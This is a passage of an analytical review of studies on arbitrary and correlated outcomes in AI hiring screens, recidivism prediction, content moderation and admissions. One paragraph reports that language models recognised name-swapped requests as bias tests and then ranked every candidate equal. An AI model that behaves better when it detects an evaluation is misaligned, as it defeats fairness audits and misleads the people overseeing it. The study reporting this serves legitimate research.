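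Standardising the complaints made them sound less emotional. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to notice. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for any human reviewer.

### Which résumé comes first

Screening software often compares applicants, and the order in which it reads them can affect its choice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models with public weights on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of a job and made others by removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones, so they knew which of two résumés was stronger.

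All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so this doesn't quite show that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, as Roy and colleagues infer, but it is bad enough that a better-qualified applicant loses her advantage by being listed first. When the models chose one of four résumés, shown in all 24 possible orders, they picked the strongest most often when it came last and less often the nearer it was to the top.

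Names mattered much less. The researchers put 80 names on each résumé, half with surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes, and found no significant difference between the two groups. But one model gave the same IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Another gave a legal résumé 78 with a protected-group surname and 55 with one outside the group. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases afterwards, so they may just be extreme examples of noise.

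The summary "little or no bias" is too generous to one model, Nemotron. In a separate test using names associated with five racial and ethnic groups, it produced 29 significant differences between groups. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. The other three models showed no significant differences.

The preference for later résumés does not appear in every experiment. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial and gender groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In rankings of four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. That was about twice the largest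 effect of race or gender on the rankings, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal. Roy and colleagues used different models and instructions, so it is hard to say why their experiment favored the last candidate and this one favored the first. An employer would need to test its own system to correct for the effect.

A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what each request was for. When the four candidates differed only in name, the models called the request a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time and ranked all four as equal every time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings that hid the names among candidates of varying quality, which the models described as a test only 2% of the time. The finding about order comes from comparisons between candidates with real differences.

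An order effect does not necessarily favor any group, but it can favor some national origins if the software sorts applicants by surname, because surnames vary with national origin and the same people then always benefit.

An employer can submit each pair of résumés in both orders and treat a change of answer as a tie. This takes two model runs for a pair, but ten résumés compared together have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Having the model score each résumé separately is simpler and removes the effect of order, though not the effect of presentation.

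### The same qualifications in other words

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used separate scores of this kind. They invented 102 candidates, six for each of 17 occupations, and wrote every candidate's résumé in five ways: an ordinary version with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with the polish of AI-written prose, and one with the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts words from a complicated layout. An automatic check removed versions that lost or added relevant facts. Six small open models scored each résumé, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

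Changing the presentation of both résumés reversed or otherwise changed the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. When one candidate was stronger, the most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored that candidate higher 78% of the time, but its results still changed in 29.6% of comparisons. For one model, the researchers published the rate for each kind of change. Jumbled layout changed the most results, at 47%, followed by AI polish at 40%. A two-column résumé could easily produce this sort of jumbled text, but the model with the published breakdown was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding strong candidates.

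These rates are much higher than Priest's but not comparable with them. About a fifth of the pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a change. Some tie-break between equals is unavoidable, and letting a résumé's layout decide does nobody a serious wrong unless it does so at every employer. A change can also correct a mistake. The models were also small, and larger ones may change their decisions less often. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, and models did worse as the two résumés became more alike.

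Keyword matching was far more stable. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, changed only 4% of its comparisons in Chen and Xiao's experiment, although the researchers had made its task easy by deliberately keeping many of the important phrases in every version. But it scored the stronger candidate higher in only 49% of the relevant pairs. An employer that bought software for its low flip rate alone could therefore choose a tool that consistently scores weaker candidates higher.

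### The same file on another run

Decisions can change even when the wording stays the same. Privacy International found that identical CVs got different scores. Such changes may not show in the totals. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice, with the same instructions, to pick relevant items from 1,131 research records. The second run kept only 16 more records than the first, but the runs disagreed about 94 records (8.3%), with 39 kept only in the first run and 55 only in the second. Of the 316 records that were actually relevant, 29 were kept in only one run.

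In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) repeated a résumé screen three times on 191 artificial applications they designed to be borderline. They compared two procedures. In one, a single request to a model produced a score. In the other, two AI agents exchanged messages, one presenting the evidence in the résumé and the other assessing it against the job advertisement.

With GPT-5.5 and the original cut-off, the single request passed only two of the 191 applications in some runs and failed them in others. But it passed very few borderline applications, 26 in 573 decisions. When Gao and Jiang lowered its cut-off until it passed 150, as many as the two agents did, the number of applications with mixed results rose to 15, compared with 28 for the two agents. The model and its scores were the same under both cut-offs, but more applications scored close to the lower one,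 where a small change in score is enough to change the result.

The share of all applications with mixed results also understates how often applications that passed at least once failed in another run. In the three runs at similar pass rates, 58 applications passed the single request at least once, and 15 of them (26%) also failed at least once. With the two agents, it was 28 of 64 (44%). With Claude Opus 4.7, the shares were 33% for the single request and 51% for the two agents.

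Gao and Jiang took the applications that had passed all three runs and screened them three more times. Across both models, 11 of the 71 that had always passed with the single request failed at least one of the new runs, as did 11 of the 56 that had always passed with the two agents. Reversals would be less common among clearly strong or clearly weak applicants. But an employer with many more good applicants than interviews must choose among people who are hard to tell apart, and a second run of the same software may invite some different people.

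## Whether equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Software that gives the same answer on every run can still treat an applicant arbitrarily, because the developer might just as easily have chosen a different model. In recent studies of prisoner release and online abuse, any two equally accurate models agreed on more than nine cases in ten, but at least one model gave a different answer in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

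### Where the disagreement comes from

An employer's records may cover 2,000 past employees and leave out most of what made them good or bad at the job, so many different rules fit the records about equally well. The rule the developer ends up with depends partly on which records were used for training. If the employer had kept records for one more year, or had set aside a different random fifth of them for testing, the same training procedure would have produced a somewhat different model.

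Changing the random seed can have a similar effect even when the data stay the same. A neural network typically starts from random numbers and processes the records in random order, and both affect the rule it learns. The developer's choices about how to treat missing answers, which features to keep and how complicated a model to allow can also affect the rule.

Ganesh and colleagues sort these decisions by reason. Some are intentional, as when a developer picks a simple model so that people can check it. Others are conventional, as when a developer copies a popular default setting without asking whether it suits the task. Others, such as the choice of random seed, are arbitrary. Most real decisions mix all three. Convention makes different developers' models more alike. This reduces predictive multiplicity across an industry but makes it more likely that every employer rejects the same person.

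### Three ways to measure it

Suppose a developer trains three models on the same task and keeps Model 1. All three models assess the same five applicants. Each gets three right, wrongly refuses one qualified person and wrongly accepts one unqualified person.

| Applicant | Qualified? | Model 1 (chosen) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 1/3 |
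| Ben | No | Accept | Accept | Refuse | 1/3 |
| Cara | Yes | Accept | Refuse | Accept | 1/3 |
| Dan | No | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 1/3 |
| Eve | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 |

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one other good model would reverse. Model 2 reverses the chosen model's predictions for Ana and Cara, and Model 3 reverses those for Ben and Dan, so ambiguity is four of the five people, or 80%.

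Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the chosen model with one other model. Either replacement changes two of the five decisions, so discrepancy is 40%. It is lower than ambiguity because no single replacement changes all four decisions that count toward ambiguity.

Self-consistency is the probability that two models picked at random agree about a given person. If B models judge her, of which B₁ accept and B₀ refuse, then:

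self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [B(B − 1)]

For Ana this is 1 − (2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (3 × 2) = 1/3. The average over all five applicants is 7/15, or 47%, so two of these models picked at random disagree about a random applicant 53% of the time. This 53% is like the flip rate, except that the model changes instead of the wording. With many models, self-consistency is lowest when they split evenly, at just under one half.

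Ambiguity can rise but not fall as a developer adds models, because one model that disagrees with the rest is enough for a person to count as ambiguous. Average self-consistency may rise or fall. None of the three measures shows whether a decision is correct, since models that all wrongly refused Eve would be perfectly consistent about her.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When there are only two possible answers, the models disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Models 2 and 3 reach this limit: each is wrong about two people and they share no mistakes, so they disagree about four. Predictive multiplicity is likely to be worst where predictions are poor, as they are for reoffending.

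### Early results on reoffending

Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced ambiguity and discrepancy in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). They studied eight American data sets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, using linear models, which add up points for features such as age and previous offences. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction. If its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, the person counted towards ambiguity.

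One data set, with 5,380 records, came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The best linear model was wrong about 32.7% of the people it was trained on. Ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across all eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

These figures show how many predictions a good model could reverse, but an ordinary developer would probably find fewer reversals. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models on the ProPublica data by varying the settings of a standard method, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. A developer who tries a few settings and finds little disagreement therefore can't conclude that good models rarely disagree.

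### How variance distorts measurements of fairness

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced self-consistency and measured how sensitive a training procedure is to its data. They drew random samples from the same training records, used the same procedure to train a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for people outside the training data. They did not require the models to be equally accurate, so the sensitivity they measured overlaps with predictive multiplicity but is not the same thing.

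With 101 random forest models trained on the ProPublica data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the choice of training sample decided their prediction much as a coin toss would. The models' average error rates still differed little between racial groups.

This variation also makes bias hard to measure. Suppose a training procedure wrongly flags 14% of each of two groups on average, but the rates vary by a few points with the training sample. One model might flag 17% of group A and 11% of group B, while another does the reverse. A researcher who trains only one of them will report a bias that comes from the sample, not the procedure.

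Cooper and colleagues think this has happened often, because researchers usually train only a handful of models. When they trained many logistic regression models on the ProPublica data, the models wrongly flagged, on average, 14.7% of non-white defendants who did not reoffend and 12.6% of white defendants who did not. Much of the earlier literature had reported far larger gaps. Error rates were also close to equal on most of the other standard data sets they tried, and on mortgage records from New York (244,107 entries) and Texas (576,978).

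They don't conclude that bias is imaginary, and their result does not show that COMPAS is unbiased, because they trained their own models on ProPublica's data, while ProPublica examined the scores courts actually received. A defendant is also judged by one model, not an average of many. If a court adopts a model that flags 17% of one group and 11% of the other, the people it wrongly flags suffer a real disparity, whatever other models would have predicted.

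Cooper and colleagues propose training many models and making no prediction about a person unless the models largely agree. Their threshold, a self-consistency of 0.75, requires about 85% of the models to give the same answer. In an older data set for predicting income, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people this rule set aside and 8% of the rest, compared with 17% for an ordinary model. But somebody still has to decide about the people set aside, and with random forests on the ProPublica data, that would be almost half of the people.

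### What researchers have learned since

Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and found that most researchers fix the data set or the type of model in advance. Such studies leave out decisions about collecting and cleaning data, so they may understate how much a developer's choices matter. Good models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. If a lender tells a rejected borrower what to change and then replaces its model, the advice may no longer work. Studies have also found that some methods of protecting the privacy of people in the training data increase predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models.

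In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that about equally accurate models usually agreed about the same person. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they trained 78 simple scoring models that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. They then tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, even though their weights for individual features varied widely.

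Singh and Castillo describe this as limited multiplicity, but about 30% of the people got a conflicting prediction from at least one model. As with Priest's split complaints, the two figures are compatible because most of the disagreements were lopsided, similar to a split of 14 models against 64. Most of the people with conflicting predictions were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, since the law should resolve doubt in the prisoner's favour. Compared with their ordinary models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The existing RisCanvi model missed 84% of reoffenders. The rule becomes more lenient as developers add models, so someone has to decide how many to use. The rule would be hard to apply in hiring,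 where giving one borderline applicant the benefit of the doubt may mean another gets no interview.

### Forty versions of a content moderator

Unlike the two reoffending studies, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the random seed, using language models that detect toxic posts. The researchers trained one model 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed, which affected the starting numbers in the model's final layer and the order of the training texts. They kept the 35 versions that were about as good as a widely used public model. They did the same with another model, training it 20 times and keeping 16 versions.

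| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions disagree about a text | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| At least one version dissents | 34.2% | 23.9% |

Gomez and colleagues use "arbitrariness" only for the share of texts on which at least one version dissents. They liken the 34% figure to a judge deciding a third of all cases by coin toss. That overstates the result, because a coin would split the versions evenly, and they calculate that the average split on contested texts was about 14% to 86%. Still, if only five of the 35 versions would remove a user's post, the user is unlucky if the platform happens to run one of those five.

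The texts were also difficult. Researchers had built some of the collections to defeat automatic detectors, and the public model was right about only 58% of the texts in one collection. Ordinary posts might produce less disagreement between versions. The versions disagreed more about texts that human readers had disagreed about, but they also disagreed about some on which the readers had been unanimous, so difficulty for people does not fully explain the results.

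Texts aimed at some groups got conflicting decisions more often. With the first model, the share of conflicting decisions was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% for misogynist or misandrist ones. With the second model, that gap was larger, and racist texts got conflicting decisions more than twice as often as misogynist or misandrist ones. Elsewhere in the article, Gomez and colleagues give 38% for texts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist ones without saying which model they mean, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

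They regard any such difference between groups as discrimination. But they group texts by whom each one attacks, not by who wrote it. If versions disagree more about racist posts, the targets of racism get less dependable protection. Finding out whether a platform removes Black users' posts more arbitrarily would require knowing who wrote each post.

### Unequal arbitrariness behind equal averages

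One group can face more arbitrary decisions than another even if every model treats the two groups the same on average. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a developer trains five models. In each group, every model accepts 50 people, wrongly refusing ten qualified applicants and wrongly accepting ten unqualified ones. Whichever model the developer keeps, the impact ratio is 1.00 and the two groups' error rates are equal.

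In group A, all five models make the same 20 mistakes, so the choice of model affects nobody. In group B, each model makes its 20 mistakes about different people. Together they misjudge each of the group's 100 members once, so everyone's outcome depends on which model the developer chooses. Ambiguity is 0% in group A and 100% in group B, but an auditor who examined only the chosen model would find no difference between the groups.

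Group B is not necessarily worse off. If five employers each used a different one of the models, all five would refuse the same ten qualified people in group A, while every qualified person in group B would be refused by exactly one. Someone who thinks a single arbitrary refusal is wrong will worry about group B, but Creel and Hellman's theory gives more reason to worry about group A.

Ganesh and colleagues note that groups with little or poor data often face more arbitrary predictions, but which group fares worst can depend on the data set and the measure. Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants in one data set, on violent crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a study of risk scores, reports ambiguity in rearrest prediction of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.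 Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency in the ProPublica data, but in the income data predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

### An experiment in college admissions

These studies all compare model outputs. When a person makes the final decision, the choice of model matters only if it changes what that person decides. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether it does at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic, and its admissions office wanted another signal to help officers divide their attention among a growing number of applications.

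The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and kinds of information, including grades, essays and activities. The researchers trained Model 1 on the previous year's applications and Model 2 on those from the previous two years. Their AUCs on earlier applications were 0.869 and 0.878, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Model 2 was slightly better, but its older data might have been out of date, so the researchers considered either model a reasonable choice.

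Officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to be admitted. For each of 19,545 applications, officers were randomly shown the score from either Model 1 or Model 2, without knowing which. No score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Officers still read the application, including recommendation letters, which neither model used.

The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. The average difference was about one and a half points, and disagreement was most common in the middle of the range. Officers saw one of the two scores at random, so Lee and colleagues could compare applicants shown with their higher score to similar applicants shown with their lower one.

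| | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 4.20% | 4.48% |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 3.71% | 4.27% |

Overall, seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). There was no clear effect in any demographic group the researchers examined, or among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

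The choice of model therefore had no detectable effect on admissions, but the experiment rules out only an average effect of more than about one percentage point. About 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of one point would have raised their chances by a quarter.

A real influence should also grow with the difference between the scores, but Lee and colleagues found no such pattern. Their breakdown reverses the signs for cases in which Model 1 gave the higher score, as the admission rates beside them show. With the signs corrected, the higher score seems to have raised the admission rate by one to four percentage points when the scores were two or three points apart, whichever model gave it. But it seems to have lowered the rate when they were five points apart, which makes little sense as an effect of the score. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the breakdown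 compares so many small groups.

The experiment also measured an average effect, in which opposite changes cancel, as they do in the group gap. If some officers followed the score and others reacted against it, many individual decisions could have depended on the model without moving the average. Each applicant received only one decision, so nobody can directly count how many decisions depended on the model.

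Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or used them but discounted small differences. If the officers mostly ignored the scores, that would explain why the scores did little harm, and an employer whose recruiters relied on scores more heavily could see a larger effect. Lee and colleagues also cite research in Virginia, where judges did respond to risk scores and gave longer sentences to defendants with higher ones, although they made exceptions for the young.

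A human reviewer is therefore a plausible safeguard when the reviewer is experienced, reads the whole file and is free to disagree with the score. Few résumé filters meet these conditions. If software rejects an application before anyone opens it, a reviewer cannot correct the decision. The experiment also does not show that the officers' own decisions were consistent, since it tested only whether the models' arbitrariness affected those decisions.

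### The search for a less discriminatory model

Discrimination lawyers see an opportunity in predictive multiplicity because, if many models are equally accurate, a company whose model disadvantages a protected group can probably find another that is as accurate and has a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such a model almost always exists, unless the company already happens to have chosen the least discriminatory one.

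This matters at the last step of a disparate-impact claim, when the applicant proposes an alternative, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also points out. But an applicant rarely has the data or money to train rival models, whereas a developer compares many models anyway. Black and colleagues would therefore require companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before they use one with a disparate impact. In their view, a company can't call its model necessary if it could have found an equally good one that excludes fewer members of the group.

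Black and colleagues find some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described searching for alternatives as the worker's task, but Black and colleagues argue that the Court never expressly ruled out the earlier approach. They hoped federal agencies would adopt the duty through guidance. That is unlikely now that the government has largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, but a court could still adopt it.

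Black and colleagues' main practical example is Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried other combinations of input features and training settings, and found versions that performed comparably with a smaller disparity. Black and colleagues accept that a search won't always reduce the disparity much, because a very accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute and nobody knows in advance which changes will help most. Ganesh and colleagues add that a developer who searches through enough models may find one that passes a particular fairness test but is no fairer in use.

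Finding an equally accurate model with less disparity may not make decisions less arbitrary for individuals. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.60. The developer finds two equally accurate alternatives that each accept 40 men and 40 women, so both have a ratio of 1.00. But each alternative accepts 15 men and 15 women whom the other refuses. Either one removes the disparity, and the developer's choice between them determines the outcomes of 60 people.

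With real data, comparing gaps between groups may not single out one model. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among good models of rearrest by picking the one whose accuracy differed least between African Americans and other defendants, but 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that measure too. Singh and Castillo's 78 models all came from a search for smaller gaps between groups, yet they gave conflicting predictions for 30% of prisoners.

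Researchers disagree about whether fairness requirements make individual decisions more or less arbitrary. Singh and Castillo suspect that their requirements reduced disagreement between models by ruling out some possible models. Ganesh and colleagues cite studies in which fairness requirements increased disagreement, though averaging several models could reduce it and keep the gains in fairness. A developer could therefore look for several less discriminatory models and combine their predictions. That would help most people whose result depends on the random seed, but when the models are evenly split about someone, adding one more could still change that person's result.

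## Whether the same people are refused everywhere

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer's model can still find work if other employers' models make different mistakes. Researchers usually find that separate systems make mistakes about the same people more often than expected by chance. But in hiring, nobody yet knows how many of the people rejected by every system would have done the job well.

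### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare the share of people whom every decision-maker fails with the share expected if the failures were independent:

shared-failure ratio = (share of people whom all k deciders fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people whom the first decider fails, and so on. Suppose two employers each refuse 20% of applicants. If their refusals were independent, 4% of applicants would be refused by both. If 10% are in fact refused by both, the ratio is 10/4, or 2.5.

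Dividing by the expected share accounts for the many failures that inaccurate systems share by chance alone. But the resulting ratio is hard to compare across settings, because its maximum depends on the failure rates and the number of deciders. For two employers who each refuse 20% of applicants, the maximum is 5, reached when they refuse exactly the same people. It is 25 for three such employers, and 50 for two who each refuse only 2%.

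A "failure" in this formula can be either a wrong answer or a refusal. Researchers can count shared mistakes only if they know the right answer. Otherwise they have to count refusals, and the total includes people whom every employer was right to refuse.

### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues suspected that systems built from the same components would fail the same people. In one test they used American census records to train models for three tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the three models either on the same people's records or on separate random samples of the same size. They then divided the rate at which all three models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Sharing the records generally raised this ratio, although in some runs it made no difference or lowered it. Error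 rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the change.

Comparing racial groups would have missed most of it too. When the researchers calculated the ratio for groups instead of individuals, it stayed close to 1.

The researchers had less success with foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In experiments on celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from the same foundation model, the opposite of what they had predicted. In text classification, where they could compare only groups, the method that left the foundation model unchanged did produce the most shared failure.

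### Commercial systems and doctors

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial products rather than laboratory models. They used an audit that had run eleven data sets through systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems for each task. In all eleven data sets, the three systems failed together more often than independent systems would have. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published failure rates for four of the data sets.

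| Task | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5.1 |
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1% | 0.004% | about 260 |

The spoken-command systems have by far the highest ratio but the fewest shared failures, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how many people every system fails.

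When one company's system improved, the improvement did little for cases that both rivals got wrong. Such cases made up 27% of those the system could have fixed, but only 10% of its gains on average. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 mistakes that both rivals also made, but introduced 78 new ones of the same kind.

Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been biopsied to determine which were malignant. Both pairs got the same photographs wrong more often than chance would predict, the dermatologists even more so than the models. Two doctors are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that human mistakes are independent. The models' rate of shared failures was 8.2 percentage points above the expected rate on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, while the dermatologists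 showed no significant difference by skin tone.

Some photographs are harder to judge, which explains part of the pattern. On lesions that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict. On pictures of facial expressions, all three commercial systems failed more often when human labellers disagreed, but they also failed on some pictures that nearly every labeller read the same way. In both cases, the researchers could identify the shared failures as mistakes by checking them against an independent answer.

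### Errors that language models share

Employers who buy models from different companies may still get similar judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On questions with four options, guessing would produce a match a third of the time, but 71 models matched 60% of the time on average. On a second set, mostly with ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers who each choose the best model they can find may therefore move closer to a monoculture without intending to.

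The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They imagined 20 firms that all advertise the same job and interview the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, that figure fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% expected if the firms chose applicants independently at random (0.75²⁰).

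The results also support Peng and Garg's prediction that extra applications help less when firms agree. In a simulated job market, when firms chose at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent a single application. When all the firms used the same language model, an applicant who sent 30 was only about twice as likely.

The 20% figure does not account for whether the excluded applicants suited the job. The researchers acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable when a résumé is clearly a poor fit.

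### Ten models and the same pairs of candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan were mainly concerned with how shared software harms employers. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied which candidates it shuts out. They also studied whether models' agreement begins in initial training or in post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. They tested ten model families from ten developers before and after post-training, using models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

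The researchers used real job-market data to invent ten vacancies for each of 76 occupations, each vacancy with two candidates. A candidate's profile gave a name, job title, degree, school, graduation year and a few skills. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest each of eight combinations of race (black or white), sex and age (under 35 or over 45). Each model then chose which candidate to interview in 20 trials of each version, with the altered candidate listed first in half of them. A candidate's callback probability was the share of trials in which the model chose that candidate.

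Bone and colleagues count a candidate as excluded if her callback probability was below one half in at least nine of the ten models. Exclusion rose from 5.6% in the base models to 17.3% after post-training.

If each model independently had an even chance of preferring either candidate, the chance that at least nine of the ten would prefer the rival would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. If the ten models always agreed, about half of the altered candidates would be excluded, because each contest has one loser. The exclusion rate for the post-trained models was far above 1% but far below half. Losing to one rival under nine models is less serious than refusal by nine employers, since a candidate who loses to a strong rival might beat the next one.

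To find out what the models agreed about, Bone and colleagues first averaged each candidate's callback probability over all eight versions, which removes the effect of the altered name and age. The average correlation between two models on this measure rose by 0.377 after post-training. They then compared how the models' choices shifted when the name and age changed. The correlation between these shifts, which measures agreement in bias, rose by only 0.092. They conclude that most of the rise in exclusion was not directional, because it came from agreement unrelated to demographics.

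That conclusion is probably right, but the two numbers aren't shares of one total. The smaller one is a correlation between slight changes, each estimated from 20 answers, and the noise in those estimates lowers it. The larger one may partly reflect demographic bias. The rival in each pair had a randomly chosen name and age that stayed the same across all eight versions, so models biased against older people would all have favoured anyone facing an older rival, and this agreement would have counted as unrelated to demographics. The effect is unlikely to be large, since the altered candidate's race, sex and age explained only 1.6% of the variation in callbacks after post-training.

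Qualifications accounted for part of the new agreement. The researchers measured how closely the wording of each candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% after it, which suggests that the models had become better at picking suitable candidates. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it may reflect merit that word matching cannot capture, and some may reflect irrelevant details that happen to improve a candidate's chances with several models.

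Exclusion rates also depend heavily on how an employer asks the models to assess candidates. When the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the rates rose from under 1% in every group before post-training to 47–55% after it.

### What a group test would catch

In the main experiment, the ten post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. In the Olmo family, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the shift occurred mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also brought the biggest gain in attention to qualifications, so skipping it would not be an attractive remedy.

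With enough candidates, a comparison of age groups would detect this difference, but the four-fifths rule would not flag it. The share not excluded was 79.9% among older candidates and 85.5% among younger ones, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

If a developer removed the age gap by lowering the older candidates' exclusion rate to 14.5%, total exclusion would fall from 17.3% to 14.5%, so about five-sixths of it would remain. Comparing age groups would then show no gap, whether or not the remaining refusals were justified.

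### Four million applications through one vendor

The studies described so far rely on test data or invented candidates. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants whom the vendor pymetrics scored on online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics trained each model to tell the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job apart from those of random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a refusal, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and no employer could read them all. They do not know how each employer used the recommendations.

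Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently refused 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Positions differed in how selective they were, but the researchers allowed for this in their baseline and still found more repeated refusal than expected at every number of applications.

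The group that applied to ten positions had only 522 members, so 4% is about 21 people. The four-position group had 35,712 members, of whom about 3,600 received no recommendation. Of all applicants, 84% applied only once, so their records cannot be used to measure repeated refusal. The figures also count positions, and two positions could be at the same employer.

Pymetrics still had the models and reran them for the researchers on a random sample of applicants. None of the 939 people with usable results was refused by all 495 models, and even the least successful was recommended by 52. Since nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed that person. Under this limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being refused every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if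 the decisions had been independent.

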